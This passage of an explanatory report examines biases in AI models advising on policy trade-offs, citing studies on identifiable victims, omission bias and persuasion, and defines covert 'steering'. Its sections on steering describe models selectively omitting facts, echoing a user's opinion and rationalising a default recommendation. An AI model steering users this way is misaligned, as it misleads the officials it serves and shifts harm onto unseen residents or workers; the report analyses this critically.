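| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

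Some models strongly favoured the named child, while GPT-5.2 favoured the millions by 68 cents. Raiyan also describes Claude Opus 4.6 as leaning towards the millions, but its five-cent difference could easily be due to chance.

Changing the temperature setting can change which side a model favours. At the lowest temperature, GPT-5.2 gave $4.20 to the named child and $3.80 to the millions. At the higher temperature, it gave $3.00 and $4.00. GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from slightly favouring the millions to giving the named child $5.00 and the millions $2.80. Chatbot users usually cannot see or choose this setting.

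A name alone did not make the models more generous. In another experiment, adding a child's age to a bare description raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding the child's sex, name and home town lowered it to $3.27, and only a full life story raised it again, to $3.62. If this carries over to the air limit, a paragraph about a laid-off fitter's family would affect a model more than the fitter's name would.

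The number of victims had little effect once their stories were complete. Models gave $3.60 for one sick child and $3.59 for eight. In a separate experiment, the average gift fell from $3.29 for a single hungry child to $2.38 for 3 million. Failing to give more when there are more victims is not clearly a mistake, because $5 buys no more food in a large famine than in a small one. But these results give little reason to trust that a model comparing two policies will respond in proportion to the number of deaths.

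### Prompts that change the preference

Raiyan tried several ways of making the models treat the named child and the millions alike. Four versions of the task differed only in the reasoning they asked for first:

| Reasoning requested | Average gift to the named child | Average gift to the millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 |
| Step by step about the victims' suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 |
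| Step by step about lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. This is surprising because the prompt included questions about how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence makes the next one more likely, but has not checked this against the text the models wrote.

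Only the last version, which Raiyan calls utilitarian, removed the gap. It did so mainly by raising gifts to the millions, whereas analytical thinking mainly made people less generous to Rokia. Raiyan recommends building utilitarian reasoning into systems that allocate aid. That may suit a charity that has decided to save as many lives as it can, but it would be a poor default for an advisor on the air limit, because the model would assume full aggregation before describing the choice. An official who believes that no resident's small risk can justify taking away a worker's livelihood would receive advice based on the opposite view.

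Raiyan also says that joint evaluation, in which a model sees both causes at once, halves the effect, but this depends on what one compares. When the models saw both causes and had to divide $5 between Rokia, a named child, and a general fund, keeping as much as they liked, they still gave Rokia almost twice as much as the fund ($2.47 versus $1.28).

The models could nearly always describe the identifiable victim effect correctly when asked, but a short lesson on it made the effect larger. After reading the lesson, they gave the named child the same as before and the millions 18 cents less, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. Raiyan treats this as a repeat of the human result, but people who had such a lesson gave less to Rokia. When told more bluntly that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should be consistent, the models still gave more to the named child.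 Developers of AI advisors therefore cannot rely on a warning in the instructions to remove the effect.

### What the donation task can measure

In nine of the ten experiments, the model was told that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer as a person naturally would. A model trained on the psychology literature could follow this instruction by imitating the behaviour described there. Only the first experiment also cast the model as an advisor, and the headline result combines the answers it gave in that role with those it gave in the others.

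The $5 limit also hides differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 in every trial, so it is unclear which cause they would favour if they had to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro always gave the named child the maximum and might have given more without the limit. The two appeals also differed in what a gift could achieve, as they did in the human experiment.

Raiyan argues that the training that makes models helpful in conversation strengthens the effect. The main evidence comes from two versions of Llama 3 70B. The version trained to follow instructions showed an effect of 1.38 standard deviations, against 0.47 for the version without that training. The two are much closer in dollars, since the trained version gave the named child 99 cents more than the millions and the untrained version gave 86 cents more. Most of the gap in standard deviations arises because the trained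 version's answers varied less. A second pair of smaller models provides no usable evidence, because one always gave $5 and the other often failed to answer in the required format.

### A preference for doing nothing

The air limit also differs from a donation because one option is to leave things as they are. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found stronger omission bias in the models tested than in people. The omission bias test used only 13 pairs of scenarios.

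In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger set of 218 pairs in October 2026. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model is consistent if it answers "yes" and then "no", which ends the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes", which leaves the deer alive. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen opposite outcomes, and the only thing its answers have in common is that the driver does nothing.

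The same method works for the air limit. An analyst can ask a model whether the government should adopt the limit and then, in a new conversation, whether it should cancel the limit if it were already due to take effect next month. If the model answers "no" both times, following the first answer would keep the plant open, while following the second would close it.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
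|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model that chose each answer by coin toss would answer "no" to both questions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both another quarter. Comparing the first two columns therefore shows which way a model leans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself fairly rarely, but when it did, it nearly always favoured inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards intervening, and Grok 4.3 was inconsistent but did not lean much either way. In each of three families of open models, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often than the smaller one.

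These rates overstate how common the problem is in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios that drew conflicting answers from a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Across the eight models in their main test, double "no" answers averaged about 30 percent on these scenarios, but 17 percent on a random sample of all the scenarios they had written.

Another difficulty is that "no" means doing nothing in every pair, so a model that simply tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in most of their models. Answering "no" to both questions in a pair is also not necessarily a mistake. Someone might refuse to order the deer's death and also think it wrong to interfere with a friend who has decided to end its suffering. Similarly, an official could oppose a new limit but respect one that a previous government lawfully adopted.

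Lee and colleagues tested four prompts meant to reduce the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a general moral principle before applying it, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers and made models more consistent overall. Step-by-step reasoning helped here, although it increased the preference for named children. Some of the improvement was illusory, because double "yes" answers also became more common. The other two prompts had the model give a tentative answer and then either argue against it or imagine the situation with the default reversed. Both made the bias worse on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has already answered "no" uses the remaining steps to defend that answer.

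### Whose concerns models raise

The experiments so far give the model a finished description with two options. An advisor on a real regulation also has to notice who would gain or lose from it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026) compared models with the public on this task. US agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, and Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years. They asked five models how they would change 558 proposed rules, and checked the answers against comments from companies, unions, campaigners, experts and individuals.

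Depending on the model, 18 to 30 percent of its points matched one that a human commenter had made. Most of the rest were new points on topics that commenters had raised.

Spangher and colleagues also checked how often a model agreed with a commenter when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 26 percent of the unions' claims and 47 percent of those from government bodies, the group it agreed with most. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, which agreed with 61 percent of union claims and 68 percent of industry's. Other human commenters also agreed least with unions, though not to the same extent.

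The models often overlooked safety. About three quarters of the union claims in this comparison concerned it, but only 6 percent of the models' claims did. Spangher and colleagues broke down the arguments in more detail for GPT-5-mini:

| Share of claims | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural arguments | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Arguments about what is right or fair | 4.5% | 26.6% |
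| Arguments from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Outright opposition to a proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |

If a model treated the air limit the same way, it might write at length about deadlines and reporting requirements but say little about what a lost job does to a household or what it is like to live with asthma beside the plant. This would hurt the workers, the residents, and any official trying to understand what the dispute is about.

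Asking a model to write as a union or a campaign group produced more claims and different positions, but little change in the kinds of argument. When GPT-5 could draw on facts taken from comments on other rules, the share of its claims that a person had also made rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information about what these groups care about. A developer could therefore give the advisor past comments or interviews with the people affected.

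People who comment on federal rules are not a representative sample of the public, and they can be wrong. A model that makes a new point may have found something the commenters missed. Comparing models' points with public comments therefore gives better evidence of what models leave out than of whether their own points are good.

### Which way the models lean

These experiments do not show that models as a group favour either concentrated or dispersed harms. Among the newer models in Raiyan's test of identified victims, Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the named child, GPT-5.2 favoured the millions, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no meaningful preference. Several models prefer inaction, which would help the workers while the limit is only a proposal, but the residents once it is in force. Mentioning the chance of failure makes models more negative about whatever action the user is considering, so it will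 usually favour the status quo.

There is stronger evidence that a model's advice can change with details that should not matter, such as whether the user gives the probability of harm or the probability of avoiding it. The same model may therefore favour the workers or the residents depending on how the official phrases the question.

Another reason donation tests reveal little about the air limit is that they vary whether victims are identified but barely vary how concentrated the harm is. The hungry millions in Raiyan's experiments are statistical victims, but each of them faces a harm about as grave as Rokia's. None of the tests sets a large loss for each of a few people against a tiny risk for each of very many. Giving to one cause also doesn't take anything away from people who would otherwise keep it, as closing a plant does. The dilemmas in Lee and colleagues' test do involve intervening,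 but they require a "yes" or "no" answer, whereas a useful advisor would explain what the answer depends on.

A more direct test would give models the air-limit figures and change one feature at a time. The account could profile a worker or a resident, describe lives saved or deaths caused, and present the limit as a proposal or as existing law. These choices combine into eight versions, all with the same 400 workers and eight expected deaths. Researchers could ask for advice rather than a donation and see which changes alter the recommendation. They could also change how the harm is distributed, for instance by spreading the $80 million over all the residents, to test whether a model responds to concentration at all.

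Such a test would need to be repeated with each new model. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice almost three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Zhang and colleagues reworded the odds, so results for one model don't reliably predict those for another. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest mainly from the first half of 2026. Their developers have since released stronger ones. An official who uses a newer model can at least ask the question twice, in separate conversations, with the wording and the default reversed the second time. If the recommendation changes, the official knows not to rely on it.

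## When presenting a trade-off becomes steering the user

*Steering* means moving a user toward a conclusion through the way a trade-off is presented, without the user's knowledge or request. If an official asked about the air limit twice, in different words, an advisor could give the same recommendation both times and still slant each answer by choosing facts that favour one side. Every summary leaves something out, so it can be hard to say which omissions count as steering.

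### What counts as steering

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids a model from steering a user in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but this list is still a useful starting point.

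OpenAI's rule is narrower than the definition used here because it uses the word "agenda". A model that favours named children over millions of hungry people probably acquired that tendency in training, and it would be odd to call it an agenda. The model's summary of the air limit could still mislead an official, so the definition doesn't require intention.

Persuasion that the user asked for does not count as steering. An official who requests a speech against the limit knows that it will be one-sided. But someone else may read what the advisor writes. If the official circulates a slanted briefing as a neutral one, the advisor has helped to steer the official's colleagues.

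A developer can also slant a chatbot without its users knowing. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know. The 2025 rules gave developers broad latitude to slant answers this way, though not in settings where users expect objectivity, such as ChatGPT itself. An industry association might therefore have been able to offer officials a free chatbot that always argued for keeping plants open, which would be steering by the definition used here.

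An advisor can openly recommend an option without steering the user. If it tells an official that it would adopt a limit because a death is worse than 50 losses of $200,000, the official can see that judgement and reject it. The recommendation becomes steering if the stated reason is not what produced it, for example if a model recommends inaction by default and then produces an argument to fit.

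Honest selection of facts is hard to distinguish from steering. One check is whether the advisor could explain its choice to the user without undermining the choice's effect. An advisor can say "I have put the deaths first because this is a health measure" and lose nothing. But if it said "I have left out the number of workers because you might otherwise reject the limit", the user would know what was missing and why, and the omission would no longer work.

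Another check is whether the advisor would apply the same rule to the other side. If it describes what a lost job does to a household, it should also describe what a fatal lung disease does to one. A single oversight, such as leaving out the victims' likely ages, is just a mistake. But an advisor that omits facts more often on one side than on the other fails this check, even if nobody designed it to.

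### Four replies to the official

Suppose the official asks what they should know before deciding on the limit. The first reply opens with two paragraphs about a fitter at the plant who has a mortgage and a disabled son, then mentions the eight deaths in half a sentence. Everything in it is true. Research on identified victims suggests that the story will have little effect on the average reader, but it leaves less room for other facts. It also helps the official picture the loss, while the reply gives no similar help with a 4-in-a-million risk of death, which is just as hard to picture. If the official had asked how the closure would affect a typical worker, the same two paragraphs would have been a fair answer.

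The second reply gives only the limit's net benefit, $16 million. It is probably worse than the fitter's story, even though it looks more neutral because it contains no emotive words. An official can tell that the story dwells on one person, but can't tell from "$16 million" alone that the figure combines eight deaths with losses to 400 workers. An economist who had asked for this number and knew how analysts calculate it would not be misled, so whether a reply steers depends partly on what the reader already knows.

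In the third case, the official asks whether it isn't absurd to ruin 400 families over a rounding error in the death rate. The advisor agrees and lists the workers' losses, but leaves out that about eight people would die. This omission makes the official more confident in an opinion they already held. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users may explicitly ask OpenAI's models to take a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. The official asked a leading question but did not ask for a one-sided answer.

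The advisor may still use what the official has revealed about their values. It could explain that someone who compares people's prospects one at a time has a reason to keep the present limit, and also give the expected number of deaths. Echoing a user's opinion is hard for any one user to detect, because an official with the opposite opinion would get the opposite reply, and each would think an independent advisor had confirmed their view.

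The fourth reply sets out both sides fully but declines to say which option is better, although the official has asked. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI described refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly supports the status quo. This reply discusses the topic and openly declines to recommend, so it isn't steering. It could become steering if the advisor recommends options on most other questions, because the official might then read the refusal as a warning about the limit.

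### How far chatbots move people

These distinctions matter because chatbots can influence their users' judgement. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this in an early experiment, published in 2023 as *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They repeatedly asked the ChatGPT of the time whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. They then showed 767 Americans a dilemma of this kind along with one of the answers. Participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgement without it.

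Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an official's work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. In one task, 299 Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money between public services. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had given a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants who used a slanted chatbot shifted their budgets in its direction, even when the slant went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed to shift less.

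The largest experiments used models instructed to persuade. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with information. The methods that made models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate. A version built to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but roughly 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

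*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects before the 2024 US presidential election. Among 2,306 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where voters had probably heard less about the candidates' merits during the campaign, the effects were around 10 points. The models were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts and evidence.

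These results don't show how much an advisor would sway an official by accident. The models in the two largest studies were trying to persuade, and voters who answer a survey right after a conversation have less at stake than an official who must defend a decision in public. The results do suggest that an advisor influences people mainly through the facts it supplies, which makes the bare total in the second reply more worrying than the fitter's story. The most persuasive models were often inaccurate, but nobody has shown that their false claims were what persuaded people. An advisor can also mislead an official using only true claims, which fact-checking would not catch.

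People may also absorb a model's slant while using it to write. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one answer were more likely to argue for that answer, and their opinions, surveyed afterwards, had moved towards it. An official who asks a model to draft the memo on the air limit may therefore be more exposed to its slant than one who asks it a direct question.

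### Officials and managers who ask

Officials already consult chatbots about their work. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for instance to ask what others had done. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, through a freedom-of-information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In January 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from paying fees for therapy, and included the answer in his ruling.

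Managers seem to do the same with decisions that can take away someone's livelihood. In a 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers by the careers website Resume Builder, about 60 percent said they used AI to make decisions about their direct reports. Roughly two-thirds of those managers used it when deciding on layoffs. A commercial online poll is weak evidence for the exact share, and none of these cases shows that a chatbot changed a decision. But they show that people with power over others ask for this kind of help, often in private, where no colleague or opponent can examine the reply.

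### One advisor, many decisions

A human advisor with a slant affects a few decisions, and other advisors may have the opposite slant. An AI model can advise thousands of decision-makers at once and lean the same way every time. Many people conclude that the model therefore has stricter duties than a human advisor.

Suppose that 1,000 regional governments each face a decision like the air limit, that half would adopt the limit after reading an even-handed summary, and that a slanted summary changes the decision in 4 percent of cases. If the governments rely on 1,000 human advisors, half leaning towards the workers and half towards the residents, about 20 regions wrongly drop the limit and about 20 wrongly adopt it. If they all rely on one model that leans towards the workers, 40 regions wrongly drop the limit. This leads to an expected 320 deaths, while 16,000 workers keep earnings they would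 have lost.

The slant changes the same number of decisions either way, so a resident who dies in one of those regions is no worse off because the error was widespread. But many human advisors' mistakes fall on workers in some places and residents in others, while a single model's mistakes always fall on the same kind of person, here a statistical victim who will never find out.

A shared slant is also very hard for the officials using the model to notice. An observer would need to see about 1,200 of the governments' decisions to have a good chance of telling a 46 percent adoption rate from a 50 percent one, and no single official sees more than a few. But the model's developer can put the same question to it thousands of times in an afternoon. The argument from scale therefore gives clearer support to a duty on developers to test for slants than to any particular wording in a single reply.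 Nobody can retrain 500 human advisors, but a developer can also correct the slant everywhere by retraining one model.

One reply is that no presentation is neutral, so it makes no sense to blame a model for using a slanted one. The premise is right. The advisor has to mention either the deaths or the workers first. But some presentations leave the reader able to work out the others, and some don't. From "400 workers would each lose $200,000, and each of 2 million residents has a 4-in-a-million risk of death", an official can calculate both totals. From "a net benefit of $16 million", they can calculate nothing. The lack of a perfectly neutral summary is no excuse for giving them the second one. (The merits of particular formats are a separate subject.)

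Defenders of a more opinionated advisor add that silence also favours an option. If the advisor doesn't say which choice is better, the existing limit stays in place by default, and eight people can be expected to die. This is a strong argument against leaving out facts but a weaker one for volunteering a recommendation, because the default may be the better option and the official can still ask for one.

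People also disagree about what an advisor's silence means. Baron describes a study with Miller in which American and Indian students considered someone who would donate bone marrow to a dying person only if a friend advised it. The friend says nothing. When explaining their answers to this and a similar case, 62 percent of the Indian students and 21 percent of the Americans mentioned the friend's responsibility to give advice. Americans were more likely to mention that the decision belonged to the donor (25 percent, compared with 12 percent of the Indian students). A model that never volunteers a view would therefore seem respectful to some users and negligent to others.

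Users' ability to ask again is only a partial safeguard. An official who suspects something is missing can ask who would lose from the limit, and a good model will answer. But an official who sees only the bare total has no reason to suspect an omission. The same model may also repeat the same slant when asked again. The union would probably correct a summary that left out the workers, but no one might challenge it if it left out the eight deaths.

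### Whether moral advice imposes the adviser's values

A user who asks for a recommendation may still get more of the adviser's moral views than they wanted. Baron thinks this happens whenever an adviser relies on a rule against doing harm. He starts from the idea that the basic question of morality is what advice people should give one another about their choices.

Someone who dislikes public nudity can advise others to avoid nude beaches, but they have little reason to listen, since the advice only reflects the adviser's taste. They have more reason to listen to advice that comes from wanting them to get what they value, because it serves their interests and whatever concern they have for others. Baron concludes that such advice has to be about outcomes. How an outcome comes about matters only if that affects people too.

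Baron then considers a vaccine whose side effects are as bad as the disease but less common. An official who thinks the vaccine would improve people's health, but opposes it because vaccinating causes harm, would be acting against their own view of what is good for those people. In Baron's terms, the official would be imposing a moral intuition on them "to their overall detriment". An AI advisor seems to make the same mistake if it recommends against the air limit purely because the government would be *causing* the workers' losses.

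The vaccine is an unusually easy case, though. Nobody knows who will fall ill, and Baron assumes that everyone cares equally about their health, so the best outcome is the one with the fewest sick people. He explicitly sets aside the question of how to add up gains and losses across individuals, but the air-limit example can't be resolved without answering it. The workers want to keep their earnings and the residents want to live, and knowing what both groups value doesn't settle how many lost livelihoods outweigh a death.

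An advisor that answers by adding everything up is therefore using a moral view of its own. Someone who thinks each person's complaint should be considered separately could accuse the advisor of imposing its view, just as Baron accuses people who follow the do-no-harm rule of imposing theirs. Baron could reply that summing at least counts everyone's values, while the do-no-harm rule ignores some of them. That difference matters in cases like the vaccine, where the rule leaves everyone with worse prospects. But it does little to answer the workers, who would lose under one way of combining people's values and win under another.

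It also matters whose values the advice should serve. The official asked the question, but the decision will affect 2 million residents and 400 workers. If the official is reluctant to sacrifice the workers, Baron would treat the reluctance as a moral intuition and put it aside, because it concerns how the official acts and not what the affected people want. An advisor that did this without saying so would be overriding the person it works for, but one that just went along with the reluctance would be neglecting the residents. It can avoid both by telling the official how acting on the reluctance would harm the residents.

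Officials may also have duties that an outside advisor lacks. In one of Baron's questionnaires, 84 percent of 44 American students opposed a trade agreement that would create ten jobs in Mexico for each one lost in the United States. When the students who had not favoured it imagined living in a third country, 76 percent of their answers were in favour. Most of the original opposition seems to have come from what the students thought Americans owe each other. In the air-limit example, the workers and the residents all live in the region, so this conflict doesn't arise. But the government might have promised the workers that the plant would stay open, and an advisor that reasons like a bystander could easily give such a promise too little weight.

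Under Baron's own theory, even an adviser who is sure that the total matters most has a reason not to steer. Baron argues that institutions work better when everyone knows who is responsible for which decision. Someone who takes over another person's decision, even for a good purpose, weakens that arrangement and tempts others to do the same. This harm must be weighed against the benefits, so it doesn't rule out every exception. But a model that secretly tilted its summaries towards the larger total would be taking over decisions in every government that used it, and the harm would be correspondingly large.

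### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance that bears on these questions. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. But on the points that matter for the air limit, the two companies ask for much the same behaviour.

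| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Approach questions objectively unless a user or developer asks for a perspective | Give balanced information on contested political questions, and generally don't volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones |
| Autonomy | Raise consequences the user may have overlooked, and leave the decision to them | Respect people's own choices, and avoid influence that bypasses their reasoning |
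| Candour | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Never create a false impression, even with true statements or selective framing |
| Harm to others | Respect firm safety limits, foresee the consequences of the model's actions, and attend to the people affected | Weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented |

OpenAI gives two reasons for emphasising autonomy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition, it says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic similarly notes that Claude talks to so many people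 that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

Both sets of guidance would rule out giving the official only the total if the official didn't know what it contained. Anthropic's ban on selective framing covers this directly. OpenAI's 2025 edition said that deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding was a form of lying. Both would also rule out the reply that echoes the official. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects OpenAI's rule on such replies to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

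Neither company gives much guidance on how to describe the two sides once all the facts are in. The 2025 edition's model answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has one paragraph for each side and a sentence on the values involved, but no figures. A reply about the air limit in the same style would have one paragraph on public health and one on jobs, and would look balanced whether the limit prevented eight deaths or eight hundred. OpenAI also asked models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. That works for a dispute about toxicology, but in the dispute about aggregation it is unclear whose acceptance counts, since the philosophers who defend each view and the students who refused to harm wheat growers might give very different answers.

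The new edition's advice to raise overlooked consequences has a similar gap, because different officials overlook different things. An official who has just met the union may have forgotten the residents, and one who has just read the health department's report may have forgotten the workers. Unless the model knows which group the official has overlooked, it has to cover both and decide how much space each deserves.

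Some considerations on Anthropic's list favor protecting the workers, and others favor protecting the residents. The harm to each worker is certain, while the harm to residents is less likely but more severe and irreversible. Neither group consented. Anthropic doesn't say how much weight to give likelihood relative to severity, and it wrote the list mainly to help Claude decide which requests to assist with, not to help governments choose policies.

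Under the constitution, Claude should also take special responsibility for harm it causes, and there are limits on how far it should intervene to prevent other harms. This rule is sensible for a machine that makes mistakes and acts under human supervision, but it would be questionable for a government, which exists partly to prevent harm. If Claude applied the rule to its advice, it would favour keeping the present air limit for reasons that apply to its own role but not to the official's. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

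Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, and so don't show how a model should handle difficult cases. The air limit is a difficult case. Under either company's guidance, a model may recommend an option if the official asks, but the guidance doesn't specify whether a death is worse than 50 losses of $200,000. The model's recommendation will depend on whatever answer it happened to pick up in training. The official can judge that recommendation only if the model's response includes this assumption.

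## Ways of setting out the trade-off, compared

Company guidance leaves open how a model should describe the workers and the residents once it has all the facts. Researchers who study how doctors and governments explain evidence have tested some of the options. In 2020, Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for experts explaining evidence, which Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. The rules are to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

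Kerr and colleagues rewrote two official texts to follow all five rules. One text argued for a new nuclear power plant, and 1,034 British adults read either the persuasive original or the balanced version. They rated the balanced version slightly more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 on a scale from 1 to 7). With a text about COVID-19 vaccines, average trust was about the same for both versions. On both topics, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced version more. People who read the original nuclear text trusted it less but supported the plant more strongly.

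A slanted reply can therefore work even on readers who distrust it. Because the researchers applied all the rules at once, the results don't show which ones matter. None of the five rules covers how to compare a large loss for a few people with a tiny risk for very many, so an advisor on the air limit needs more specific practices.

### Totals beside figures per person

Readers need the totals if they add up losses, and the figure for each person if they compare people one at a time. An advisor can give both with one extra clause, but few readers have a sense of how small a risk of 4 in a million is.

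In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, about $24, compared with $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Hsee argued that anyone can judge a torn cover, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

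Kogut and Ritov reported a similar reversal in a second paper from 2005. People who saw one appeal offered more to a single identified child than to a group of eight, but people who had to choose between the two favoured the group. (The large American repeat of their other work found no preference for the single child in separate judgements, so there may have been little to correct.)

A $200,000 loss is easy to judge on its own, like the torn cover, while a 4-in-a-million risk is hard to judge without a comparison, like the number of entries. Showing the workers' losses next to the residents' risk only partly solves this, because the official still has to compare earnings with deaths. Hsee's buyers could compare entries with entries, and Kogut and Ritov's participants could compare one child with eight.

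In *Putting risks into context* (The BMJ, 2021), Alexandra Freeman, who ran Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, recommends showing the same risk with and without a given measure. Comparing a risk of death with an equally unlikely lottery win does not help, because the two feel so different. Freeman also recommends stating clearly what each number is out of, because people react differently to a figure out of 100 and a figure out of 1,000.

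Even a comparison of the risk with and without the limit can make the limit's effect look small or large, depending on which deaths are counted. Suppose that without the limit, 200,000 residents will die over the ten years, 20 of them because of this pollutant. The limit would reduce total deaths in the region from 200,000 to 199,992, a change that seems negligible, but it would also reduce deaths from the pollutant from 20 to 12. An advisor that gives one of these comparisons should give the other too.

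### The charts of the AstraZeneca vaccine

In April 2021, the UK's medicines regulator reported a possible link between the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine and a rare, sometimes fatal kind of blood clot. Freeman's team drew charts for the regulator that set this harm against one benefit, the admissions to intensive care that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. The charts in Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) gave these figures for every 100,000 people vaccinated:

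| Age | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure | Clots caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | 0.2 |

Low exposure meant 2 infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the UK's rate that March. Medium meant 6, and high meant 20, the rate at the peak of the second wave. Clots outnumbered prevented admissions only for people in their twenties at low exposure.

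The charts have strengths. Both columns use the same denominator, and Freeman explains that the team chose intensive care because it seemed about as serious as the clots. Readers can also see how the balance changes with age and infection rates.

The 16-week period was a less obvious choice. The vaccine can cause a clot only around the time of the injection, but it prevents illness for as long as it works. At March's infection rate, the two figures for people in their twenties would have been equal after about 22 weeks. A chart covering six months would have shown the vaccine's benefit exceeding its risk in every age group.

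In the Winton Centre's accompanying article, the team listed other things the charts left out: hospital stays outside intensive care, long COVID, infections passed to other people, and the availability of other vaccines. The last omission mattered a great deal because the charts compared the AstraZeneca vaccine with no vaccine, but the UK's vaccination committee could choose a different one. Technology Networks' *Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the committee advised offering healthy people under 30 an alternative.

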